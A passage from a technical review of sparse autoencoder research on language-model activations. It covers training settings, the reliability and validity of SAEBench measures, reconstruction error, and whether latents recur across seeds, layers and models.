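Naihin and Stambler trained with dictionary_learning through SAEBench. They write that their recipe matches that of Gao and colleagues except for BatchTopK and their new score, but it also has elements of Anthropic's. The learning rate decays over the last 20% of training, as in Anthropic's schedule, whereas Gao and colleagues generally used no warm-up or decay. Gao and colleagues also used batches 64 times as large and fed the language model only 64 tokens of text at a time. Most importantly, they scaled every token's activation vector to the same length, a step that Naihin and Stambler do not list.

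The dictionary_learning library might also help explain their standard SAE's explained variance of −184 on the longest vectors. An SAE that another group trained for SAEBench scored −136 on the same measure, so the failure was not limited to one run. If the library's outlier filter was on, both SAEs would have been tested on extreme vectors that were absent from their training data. Delisle and Tan found errors of this kind in filtered SAEs. A score that mostly ignores length would then do better partly because it works on unfamiliar lengths. This is a guess, since the filter isn't mentioned in the settings, but retraining the standard SAE with the filter off would test it.

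Even a dictionary's nominal width may not match its number of live latents. The paper's main table reports 0% dead latents, while an appendix lists only 17,300 to 18,700 live ones out of 65,536. The two figures may use different definitions of "dead". Papers that compare dictionaries of the same nominal width should report the number of live latents and state the definition used.

SAELens, the other widely used library, grew out of Joseph Bloom's work on GPT-2, and David Chanin is one of its maintainers. Both libraries include the AuxK loss by default for TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used a typical setup in their SynthSAEBench runs, limiting AuxK to half as many latents as the activation has dimensions. This rule of thumb comes from Gao and colleagues and also gives Naihin and Stambler's limit of 2,048. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the loss's weight when few latents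 were dead, so with 100 dead latents and a limit of 2,048, it would have about 5% of its full weight.

Other settings vary even between papers that share code. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used batches of 1,024 and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ (six times Naihin and Stambler's), with a decay over the final third of training. The higher rate may well suit their SAEs, which had only 4,096 latents and were trained on artificial activations, but it would be a poor default for a wide SAE on a large model.

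### Less interest in new designs

In the Gemma Scope 2 paper, McDougall and colleagues write that they are "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures" and more interested in tracing large circuits and in practical tasks such as debugging strange model behaviour. Google DeepMind says in the announcement that it has deprioritised fundamental research on tools like SAEs, though it hopes the suite will be useful to others. The decision carries some weight because the same team developed gated and JumpReLU SAEs. But it is about where to spend effort, and the team still lists how much SAEs miss and whether they beat simple baselines as open problems.

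The two Alibaba suites from 2026 fit the same pattern, since both use sparsity mechanisms published in 2024. Smaller groups are still proposing new designs. Naihin and Stambler's 14-point gain in single-latent accuracy suggests that a small change to the encoder can still make a large difference, if the gain remains over a baseline that handles long vectors properly.

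## What the quality measures can tell apart

Researchers usually defend a new SAE recipe by showing that it has a better curve of reconstruction quality against L0 than older designs, then reporting its SAEBench scores. A 2026 audit found that most of these scores are too noisy to separate similar SAEs, and that two of them can fall as an SAE improves. Reconstruction error is much less noisy, but it is a poor guide to whether the latents match features.

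### The eight measures in SAEBench

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M and scored them all the same way.

| Measure | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Splice the reconstruction into the language model and compare the loss with the loss after setting the activation to zero. |
| Automated interpretability | A language model describes a latent from examples, then uses the description to guess which new passages activate it. |
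| Sparse probing | Train a classifier for a concept, such as a profession, on only the one, two or five most relevant latents. |
| Absorption | Check how far a latent for a general property, such as "starts with S", stays silent because more specific latents have taken over part of its job. |
| RAVEL | Change latents so that the model places Paris in Japan but still has its people speaking French. The combined score averages the success of the change and the preservation of other facts. |
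| Unlearning | Force latents for hazardous biology to negative values and measure how far accuracy on biology questions falls while other knowledge stays intact. |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Train a classifier on biographies in which all professors are men and all nurses women. Delete the latents most tied to gender and see how well it then identifies professions. |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Delete the latents that matter most for one class and compare the damage to that class's classifier with the damage to the others. |

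The loss recovered is

(H₀ − H_SAE) / (H₀ − H)

where H is the model's normal loss, H_SAE the loss with the reconstruction, and H₀ the loss with the activation set to zero. If these are 2.5, 2.7 and 12.5 nats, the score is 98%. A splice cost of 0.2 nats looks small on this scale only because zeroing the residual stream does so much damage.

Better reconstruction did not reliably bring better scores on other measures. At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK had the best loss recovered and Matryoshka SAEs came fifth of the seven designs. Yet Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight measures at the usual L0 values, leading by 30–40% on SCR and absorption. Their SCR advantage did not appear on Pythia-160M, and Karvonen and colleagues suspect this is because such a small model represents the tested concepts too weakly.

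### How much a score moves by chance

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), David Chanin, who co-wrote SAEBench, checked how reliable its scores are. The audit covered sparse probing, automated interpretability, RAVEL, SCR and TPP, but not absorption or unlearning. It also covered sae-probes, a newer form of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five.

The first check ran each test five times on one Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents, changing only the evaluation's random seed. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, two SAEs tested once each must differ by about

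2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

for the difference to be significant at the 95% level. The √2 is there because both scores are noisy, and 2.776 allows for having estimated s from only five runs.

| Measure | Mean score | s | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, combined | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
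| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents deleted | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents deleted | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents deleted | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

Suppose a paper reports that a new design raises single-latent sparse probing from 0.72 to 0.74. The gain of 0.02 is below the threshold of 0.035, so one run per SAE cannot support the claim. Averaging three runs per SAE lowers the threshold to about 2.3s, or 0.020, which makes the claim borderline. Five runs lower it to about 1.5s, or 0.013. The audit gives multipliers of 1.6 and 1.0 instead of 2.3 and 1.5, but these do not follow from its formula.

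The threshold also varies between SAEs. On a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents, s was 0.004, so a gain of 0.02 would exceed the threshold even with single runs. These thresholds account only for noise in the test. Retraining the SAE from another seed also changes the score, often by more than the test noise does.

### Scores during training

Chanin next trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, one of each at k = 50 and at k = 100, and scored them repeatedly during training on 1.5 billion tokens. Reconstruction, both kinds of probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL's combined score all improved with training. TPP fell on all four SAEs when the test deleted 50 or more latents. SCR fell on both BatchTopK SAEs even when the test deleted only 10, the audit's standard setting.

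If a measure's score falls with longer training while most other measures rise, that is reason to suspect the measure. It isn't proof, because longer training could in principle improve reconstructions and make latents worse.

These four SAEs differed greatly. The spread between them in squared error was 14 times the fluctuation between checkpoints. The ratio was 5 to 7 for sae-probes and under 2 for automated interpretability.

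A second experiment was closer to the comparisons researchers usually make. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE from three seeds each, changing only the number of nested dictionary sizes sampled at each training step, and then separated the variation in each score by source.

| Measure | Setting | Training seed | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 27% | 8% | 65% |
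| RAVEL, combined | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| Automated interpretability | 16% | 11% | 72% |
| TPP, 10 latents deleted | 10% | 13% | 77% |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 5% | 71% | 24% |

In simulations with pure noise, the setting's share of the variation exceeded 20% in fewer than one in a thousand trials. Only seven of the 34 scores exceeded 20%: three measures of reconstruction, the share of live latents, two versions of sae-probes, and RAVEL's combined score. The setting's 39% share for squared error is probably too low, because some of the variation between checkpoints is real improvement during training.

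For single-latent sparse probing, each training seed gave a different winner among the four variants. Supporting the paper's gain of 0.02 would therefore require training several SAEs of each design, not just rerunning the test on the same two.

### SynthSAEBench

Low noise does not make a score valid, since a test can measure the wrong thing very consistently. Checking validity requires activations with known features, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso provide in SynthSAEBench. The program makes each 768-dimensional vector in four steps:

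1. It draws a random number for each of 16,384 features, with slight correlations between them, and marks a feature as present if its number passes a threshold. The thresholds make a few features common and most rare.
2. It applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, which form 128 trees. A feature such as "dog" can be present only if its parent, "animal", is present, and at most one child of each parent can be present at a time.
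3. It gives each remaining feature a random size. Inside a tree, a stronger parent makes its child stronger.
4. It adds up the feature directions, weighted by size, plus a constant vector.

The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of true features, because the same is probably true of dictionaries for real language models. One score is the average cosine similarity between latents and the true features they are paired with. The F1 score measures how well a latent's activity predicts whether its feature is present, counting both false alarms and misses.

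Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents on both scores, with an F1 of up to about 0.88, despite reconstructing poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, reconstructed well but had poor latents. When the researchers represented the features in fewer dimensions, Matching Pursuit explained more of the variance while its latents got worse. It was fitting the overlaps between feature directions instead of finding the features. Classifiers trained on the activations with the correct labels reached an F1 of 0.974, so the activations contained enough information to identify the features more accurately than the SAEs did.

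SAE rankings on artificial data depend on how the data is made. Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on features that were all equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none while explaining about 67% of the variance. SynthSAEBench's main comparison does not include TopK, and its nested features suit a Matryoshka SAE's nested dictionary. The published variations make the hierarchy deeper but never remove it, so Matryoshka's first place is mainly evidence that it does well on hierarchical features.

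### Why TPP and SCR fail

For the last part of the audit, Chanin built versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR for SynthSAEBench and applied them to 35 trained SAEs. A valid score should rank SAEs roughly by how well they match the true features. The table shows each score's rank correlation with that match.

| Measure | Fewest latents | Middle | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4, 16 latents) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
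| TPP (10, 100, 500 deleted) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500 deleted) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

With 10 latents deleted, TPP had no relation to quality. It did better (0.42) on features too rare for the SAE to have learned individually, which suggests that it responds to latents that mix features. With 10 deleted, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher on SCR than a perfect SAE built from the true features, although SCR looks acceptable at that setting. With 500 deleted, better SAEs tended to get worse SCR scores, plausibly because a good SAE represents the gender concept in a few latents, so most of the deletions remove something else.

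Both tests use only two datasets, and their results depend on the settings of an internal classifier. In one check with a larger group of SAEs, raising the classifier's batch size from 16 to 64 cut SCR's correlation with quality from 0.79 to 0.54. TPP's scores are very small when few latents are deleted. With 10 deleted, the Gemma Scope SAE scored 0.025, with a standard deviation of 0.010.

sae-probes avoids most of these problems. Its 113 datasets average out the quirks of any one task, and it tunes each classifier's regularisation (the penalty against overfitting) by cross-validation instead of relying on one fixed value. Its weakness is that it uses only the encoder. When Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder directions among its latents, the sae-probes score stayed at 0.881. Automated interpretability did not change either, while RAVEL's combined score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. A paper that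 claims better decoder directions therefore needs RAVEL or something like it, and SAEBench's version of RAVEL works only on Gemma-2-2B.

### What the reconstruction error contains

Squared error is steady enough to distinguish similar SAEs, but this is useful only if squared error tracks how much an SAE's errors harm the language model. In 2024 Wes Gurnee reported that replacing GPT-2 Small's residual stream with SAE reconstructions changed the next-token predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as moving the activations the same distance in random directions. If that result is right, SAE errors do more harm than their size suggests.

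Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed the gap but found that the random baseline was too mild, because real activations vary far more in some directions than in others and a completely random direction doesn't reflect this. Lee and Heimersheim instead drew pairs of random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations and used the difference between the two as the direction. Moving activations in these directions changed predictions about as much as SAE errors did at layer 6 and by a broadly similar amount at other layers, with unexplained variation between layers. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also found that GPT-2 is more sensitive to moves towards real activations than to moves in random directions. Most of the gap Gurnee reported therefore seems to come from the baseline.

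The errors still have a lot of structure. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) used a linear map to predict the error vector x − x̂ from x. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance across the Gemma Scope SAEs in their main comparison. It explained less for wider SAEs. Outside the first and last few layers, a linear function of x also explained about 80–95% of the variation in the error's squared length.

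Some of this predictability is unavoidable, because the error is part of x. If an SAE misses a fifth of the variance in every direction, and its errors are uncorrelated with its reconstructions, a linear map from x can predict a fifth of the error's variance. Much higher figures suggest that the SAE misses some directions almost entirely. Engels and colleagues similarly conclude that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large subspaces.

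The unpredictable remainder, by contrast, stayed roughly constant in size as the dictionary grew at a fixed L0, in middle layers of the two Gemma 2 models. Replacing the encoder with a slower search for the best latents reduced the total error by 3–5% but hardly changed the remainder. An SAE trained on the remainder also reconstructed its target less well than one trained on the predictable part, and its latents were less interpretable. These results suggest that the remainder contains fewer features that a wider SAE could still learn than the predictable part does.

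Adding either part back to the reconstruction lowered the language model's loss roughly in proportion to that part's size. Squared error is therefore a reasonable guide to how much the loss rises when the reconstruction is spliced into the model, but it does not show whether an SAE found the right directions. Delisle and Tan showed that one dominant direction can inflate the variance explained, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed that a wrong dictionary can score better than the right one when L0 is too low.

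### Which advantages are larger than the noise

Newer designs consistently reconstruct activations better than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty. SAEBench found this, as did separate tests of gated and TopK SAEs in 2024. However, wide ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 had the best single-latent sparse probing results in SAEBench, though that measure is noisy.

Neither JumpReLU nor BatchTopK is reliably better overall, and the two were nearly equal on SynthSAEBench. Small differences in their squared error may still be real, because that measure varies so little. TopK did far better than both on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, but no language-model test shows a similar gap.

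The evidence for Matryoshka SAEs is stronger than for most new designs. They led on several SAEBench measures and had the best latents on SynthSAEBench, where results varied little between seeds. Their SCR results are weak evidence because the measure is unsound, and the audit did not check absorption. In the audit, different Matryoshka settings were also hard to tell apart, which is a reason to avoid finer claims.

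Naihin and Stambler's single-latent classifiers gained 14 percentage points, averaged over three seeds. This is four times the sparse probing threshold, so noise is unlikely to explain it. The bigger concern is that their baseline failed on long vectors. Whitening's gain of 5 to 6 points also exceeds the threshold, but its 372% improvement was on TPP and deserves little weight. Karvonen's fine-tuning raised some SAEBench scores and lowered others, but noise alone would also produce mixed results.

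Differences in code can also be mistaken for differences between designs. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examined a TopK SAE with an added term from probability theory. When the noise level is fixed, this term is equivalent to an ordinary penalty on squared activations. Two independently written versions gave matching results only after their implementation details were matched.

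## Whether the same latents return across seeds, layers and models

If a latent matches something the language model uses, it should reappear in another SAE trained on the same activations. Published estimates of how often this happens range from about 1% to more than 90%. The lowest figures probably come from SAEs with too little training. In the largest experiment, the latents that reappeared accounted for most of the reconstruction, while many of those that didn't fired rarely, on word fragments.

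### Counting matches

An SAE's latents have no natural order, so researchers pair latents from two SAEs by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. Most count a similarity of 0.7 or more as a match. Such matches are very unlikely to arise by chance, because two random directions in 768 dimensions nearly always have a cosine within about 0.1 of zero.

The simplest rule matches each latent in SAE A to the most similar latent in SAE B, so several latents in A can share a partner. Hungarian matching gives each latent exactly one partner and chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity. Under the mutual-nearest-neighbour rule, a pair counts only if each latent is the other's best match. The table gives invented similarities between two SAEs with four latents each.

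| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A3 | 0.80 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| A4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

A1, A2 and A3 all match B1, so the best-cosine rate is 75%. Hungarian matching pairs A2 with B1 and A1 with B2 because this raises the total similarity, and its rate is 50%. Only A1 and B1 are each other's best match with a similarity above 0.7, so the mutual rate is 25%.

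Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that best-cosine and Hungarian matching pick nearly the same latents on real SAEs. Requiring the encoders to match as well can change the share of matched latents far more. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, count a latent as shared only if encoder and decoder matching choose the same partner, both with a similarity of at least 0.7. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, used both decoder matching alone and the stricter test on Pythia-70M. In one set of SAEs, about 50% of latents had a decoder match, but only about 35% passed the stricter test.

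A decoder similarity of 0.7 is also a fairly loose standard. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, gives a formula for the squared difference between what two latents add to the activations, relative to the squared size of the first latent's contribution:

1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the decoder similarity, ρ is the cosine between the two latents' activations across all tokens, and r is the size of the second latent's activations relative to the first's. If both latents activate identically and c is 0.7, the difference is 2 − 1.4 = 0.6. Li also removed each latent and its Hungarian partner separately and compared the effects on the model's output. A pair passed if the effects differed by at most 0.25, and 12% to 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and width. These were vision models, so the rates may not carry over to language models.

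### Why the rates differ so much

The best-known result on seed stability, Paulo and Belrose's figure of 30% for Llama 3 8B, comes from a feedforward (MLP) layer, not the residual stream. The lowest rates are in *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026), which studies how setting some of a language model's weights to zero affects SAE latents. The table compares these results with the main experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues. All the SAEs in the table use TopK.

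| Study | Activations | Width | Training tokens | Matching rule | Match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP | 131K | Not stated | Hungarian, encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, MLP | 33K | 8 billion | Hungarian, encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16K | 1 billion | Best decoder cosine | 75% |
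| Borobia and colleagues | Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, residual stream | 9K to 18K | 1.5 million, reused | Mutual nearest neighbours, decoder | 1.1–3.9% |

Two of these groups tested layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with dictionaries of similar width. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 56% of latents had a match in at least 95% of other runs. Borobia and colleagues found a match for fewer than 4%. The mutual rule is stricter, but it could explain a gap this large only if most latents matched the same few partners.

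Borobia and colleagues trained on activations from 1.5 million tokens. Most of their runs had 20,000 steps with a batch of at least 2,048, so they drew at least 41 million samples and used each token about 27 times or more. The Llama runs had 12,000 steps, or at least 24.6 million samples. Reusing tokens is probably not the main problem, since Delisle and Tan reused 5 million tokens about 16 times and still got a sharing rate of 58% on Gemma 2 2B. The number of updates looks more important. Naihin and Stambler used the same learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁵, but for about 244,000 updates instead of 20,000. Borobia and colleagues' SAEs also left 41% of the variance unexplained on the unpruned Gemma 2 2B, which suggests that they were undertrained.

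An SAE can achieve good reconstruction before its latents have stabilized, though. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with reference SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B came within about 0.007 of the reference in loss recovered, on average. But when they matched the latents of one BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens to those of the reference, only 2.2% passed Paulo and Belrose's test. At 50 million tokens, 28.9% did.

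Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increased the overlap between seeds, while more latents or a higher k reduced it. But widening the dictionary does not always reduce overlap. When Gerasimov and colleagues went from 16K to 65K latents, the share that almost never recurred fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. No study has varied the model, site, width, training length, sparsity mechanism and matching rule together, so it is unknown how much each contributes to the differences between results.

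### When SAEs share their starting weights

Latents in two SAEs can also match because the SAEs started from the same weights. Latents that barely move from their starting directions during training will match across SAEs with the same seed, whatever the SAEs were trained on. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every Gemma Scope SAE used the same initial seed. They warn that the shared seed probably contributed to the matches Balagansky and colleagues found between Gemma Scope latents in adjacent layers.

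The pruning study may have the same problem. With 30% of Gemma 3's weights removed, 52% or 67% of latents matched those of the unpruned model, depending on the pruning method. When SAEs were trained on the unpruned model from two different seeds, only 2.7% of latents matched. Borobia and colleagues take this gap as evidence that the matches reflect the language model. But their reference SAE for the pruned models used seed 0. If the SAEs for the pruned models also started from seed 0, the shared starting weights could explain much of the gap.

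This would also explain their surprising finding that rare latents survive pruning best. In Gemma 3 with 30% of weights removed by magnitude, 76% of the rarest fifth of latents had a match, compared with 15% of the most frequent fifth. Rare latents receive fewer updates, so they would stay closer to a shared starting point. Comparing an autoencoder trained with seed 0 on the original model to one trained with seed 1 on the pruned model would test this.

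Ghosh and colleagues' SAEs also seem to share starting weights. In two of their three published examples, the matched latents have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the runs were unrelated. Their match rates may therefore be higher than they would be with different seeds.

### Which latents return

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs with k = 64 on layer 7 of GPT-2's residual stream. They used the same activations in the same order for every SAE, so only the starting weights differed. For each latent in one SAE, they calculated a reappearance rate, which is the fraction of the other 95 SAEs that contained a match. The average rate was about 0.75. About 52% of latents were stable, with a rate of at least 0.95, and about 10% were unstable, with a rate of at most 0.05.

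The unstable latents contribute little. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one, which gave the unstable group about 1.6 times as many activations in total. Removing the unstable group still lowered explained variance only slightly and raised the language model's loss modestly. Removing the smaller stable group hurt both measures much more. These results are compatible with Delisle and Tan's finding that the few highest-ranked latents often fail to recur, because random samples of latents would contain very few of those.

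Many unstable latents respond to spelling. Their descriptions typically mention words starting with "Tor" or containing "cran", while descriptions of stable latents mention things like reflexive pronouns or the phrase "no longer". Among latents with fairly accurate descriptions, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones. Given only the descriptions and some labelled examples, GPT-5 correctly classified 88 of 100 latents as stable or unstable.

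Paulo and Belrose found that some unmatched latents still have clear meanings, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Even with nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one SAE had no match in the other eight. A researcher who trains one SAE will therefore miss some interpretable latents that another seed would have found.

The sparsity mechanism also affects stability. The next table shows some of Gerasimov and colleagues' results for GPT-2 SAEs of the same width. Hierarchical TopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of k.

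| SAE | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |

An L1 penalty makes latents more stable but worsens reconstruction at the same L0. The SAEs in the second and third rows have nearly the same explained variance, and the ReLU SAE is much more stable but uses almost three times as many active latents. Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK ones, and they cite earlier work in which smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 shared more than 90% of their latents across seeds. For TopK, the unstable share fell with longer training but levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion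 tokens.

### Several valid ways to divide a concept

Individual unstable latents rarely recur, but they occupy a similar space in each run. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions in one SAE, and the classifier worked almost as well on another. The main subspace of the unstable directions in one run also captured those in other runs well. The researchers suggest that each SAE represents the same space using different axes.

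*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) explains why this could happen. Some concepts vary continuously, and language models seem to represent them as curved surfaces, or manifolds, instead of single directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, days of the week form a loop. An SAE can cover such a surface with a few directions that span it, or with many latents that each respond to one part of it. Several sets of latents may do this equally well.

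For example, three directions in a plane at 0°, 120° and 240° can produce any point in it from at most two non-negative activations. So can three directions at 60°, 180° and 300°. If the data are spread evenly around the plane, the two sets are equally accurate and equally sparse, yet the highest cosine between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is 0.5. By the usual rule, none of the latents recur, though both SAEs represent the same plane.

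Gerasimov and colleagues tested a similar case with artificial activations in 32 dimensions. They placed 20 of 100 known features in one plane and did not constrain the other 80. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, while latents for the 20 reappeared at a rate of about 0.25.

The evidence is less direct for real models. The unstable directions in GPT-2 fill about 500 of its 768 dimensions, while an equal number of stable ones fill 620. Two runs could easily share most of a 500-dimensional space without finding the same small set of concepts. Many unstable latents also respond to word fragments, which do not obviously form a continuous scale like temperature. Different choices of axes probably explain some of the instability, but nobody has shown that they explain most of it.

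### Remedies and their costs

Jedryszek and Crook added a small penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights. On Pythia-70M, the share of live latents that passed the strict test across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty killed about 90% of the latents. At k = 40, the number of live latents fell from 16,384 to 1,699, so the number of shared latents rose less sharply than the share, from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty helps mostly by reducing the dictionary to a better size, but they did not compare it with an ordinary SAE of about 1,700 latents.

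Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues developed for vision models, tie decoder directions to examples from the training data, leaving less room for different solutions. Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstructions from them on text. Li cites Brzozowski and Chung, who attribute the method's stability to its initialisation and to how researchers score it, so part of the gain may come from similar starting points. Reweighting the reconstruction error as whitening does reduced instability in Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, but made reconstruction much worse.

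Pooling latents from several runs avoids most of that loss. Gerasimov and colleagues merged the dictionaries of independently trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 16,384 latents with the highest reappearance rates. After brief tuning on about 2 million tokens, the new SAE explained almost as much variance as a standard one. Its automated interpretability score was higher (0.850 against 0.818), and differences on three other SAEBench measures were small. The method requires training all the source SAEs first, though a modest number was enough. Some latents became less reproducible during tuning, perhaps because directions that vary between runs still help with reconstruction.

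Changing the training data may also help. Cho and colleagues report that SAEs were more stable when trained on text generated by the language model itself than on instruction datasets, but they report no such gain over general web text.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should routinely measure consistency between runs. They propose a score based on the average similarity of matched latents, and report 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language model activations. Because the score is an average, it doesn't mean that 80% of latents are shared. If half the matched pairs had a similarity of 1.0 and half had 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half would count as shared. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, also recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction loss. Because the rates depend so much on the method, such reports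 should state the matching rule and whether the runs shared starting weights.

### Across layers

Each layer adds to the residual stream without erasing it, so one might expect a latent that becomes active at one layer to stay active at later ones. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* tests this by training a single SAE on activations from every layer, treating each layer's vector as a separate example. All layers share one dictionary, so latents don't have to be matched across layers.

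Over 10 million tokens, most latents were active at several layers, but on any single token a latent was usually active at only one. The researchers measured this spread as the variance of the layers at which each latent was active. For example, a latent that is active at layer 3 on half its tokens and at layer 9 on the other half has a variance of 9 over the whole text but zero on each token. In the SAEs studied, the variance on a single token was about 1–10% of the same latent's variance over all tokens.

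The same direction can therefore be useful at many layers, but individual latents do not usually follow a piece of information through the model, possibly because the model represents the same information differently at different depths. The researchers tried to correct for this by using learned maps to translate each layer's activations into the form used at the last layer, but the overall pattern remained. The multi-layer SAEs also lose a fair amount of information. Splicing their reconstructions into the model raised its loss by 0.40 to 0.57 nats on Pythia models and 1.48 nats on Gemma 2 2B.

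Latents that are stable across seeds also seem more likely to persist across layers. Gerasimov and colleagues found that in GPT-2, stable latents were much more likely than unstable ones to have a match in the next layer. Stable latents were also more common in later layers.

### Between models

Chat models start as base models, so their activations may keep many of the same directions. Connor Kissane and colleagues tested this in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (2024). SAEs trained on the base versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B reconstructed most of the chat models' activations well, but transfer failed on the first version of Gemma 2B. Fine-tuning the Mistral SAE on 5 million chat activations made it competitive with one trained from scratch on 800 million. This supports McDougall and colleagues' choice to fine-tune base SAEs for Gemma Scope 2's chat models.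 But good reconstruction shows only that the base SAE's directions are still sufficient, and an SAE trained on the chat model alone might learn different ones.

Reconstruction error can also make transfer look better than it is. Borobia and colleagues applied a Gemma Scope 2 SAE to a copy of Gemma 3 1B with half its weights removed. Pruning had raised the model's perplexity from 64 to 34,020, so it could no longer predict text. Yet the FVU rose only from 1.1% to 2.4%, and they conclude that such SAEs remain usable. Massive activations may keep the FVU this low.

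Comparing decoder directions between unrelated language models is meaningless because each model has its own activation space. Researchers can instead compare when latents are active on the same text, as Bricken and colleagues did with their two latents for Arabic script. Ghosh and colleagues cite Lan and colleagues' finding that the spaces spanned by SAE latents are similar across language models. But as with different seeds, two dictionaries can have a similar overall structure without having the same individual latents.

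## What changes with dictionary width

A wider SAE reconstructs activations more accurately, but it also changes some of the latents a narrower SAE would learn, in addition to adding new ones. As the dictionary grows, a broad latent can split into narrower ones or stop firing on some examples of the concept it appears to represent. If the dictionary is too small, related features merge. Researchers disagree about whether a large enough dictionary would converge on a fixed set of features, and the most favorable evidence comes from text embeddings, not the residual stream.

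### Splitting

Bricken and colleagues compared SAEs of different widths on the same MLP layer. A small SAE had one latent for base64, an encoding that writes data as strings of letters and digits. A larger SAE had three: one for letters, one for digits, and one for base64 that encoded ordinary text. They called this feature splitting.

Splitting can be harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a Gemma Scope SAE with one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". A researcher can easily find both and use them together.

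### Absorption

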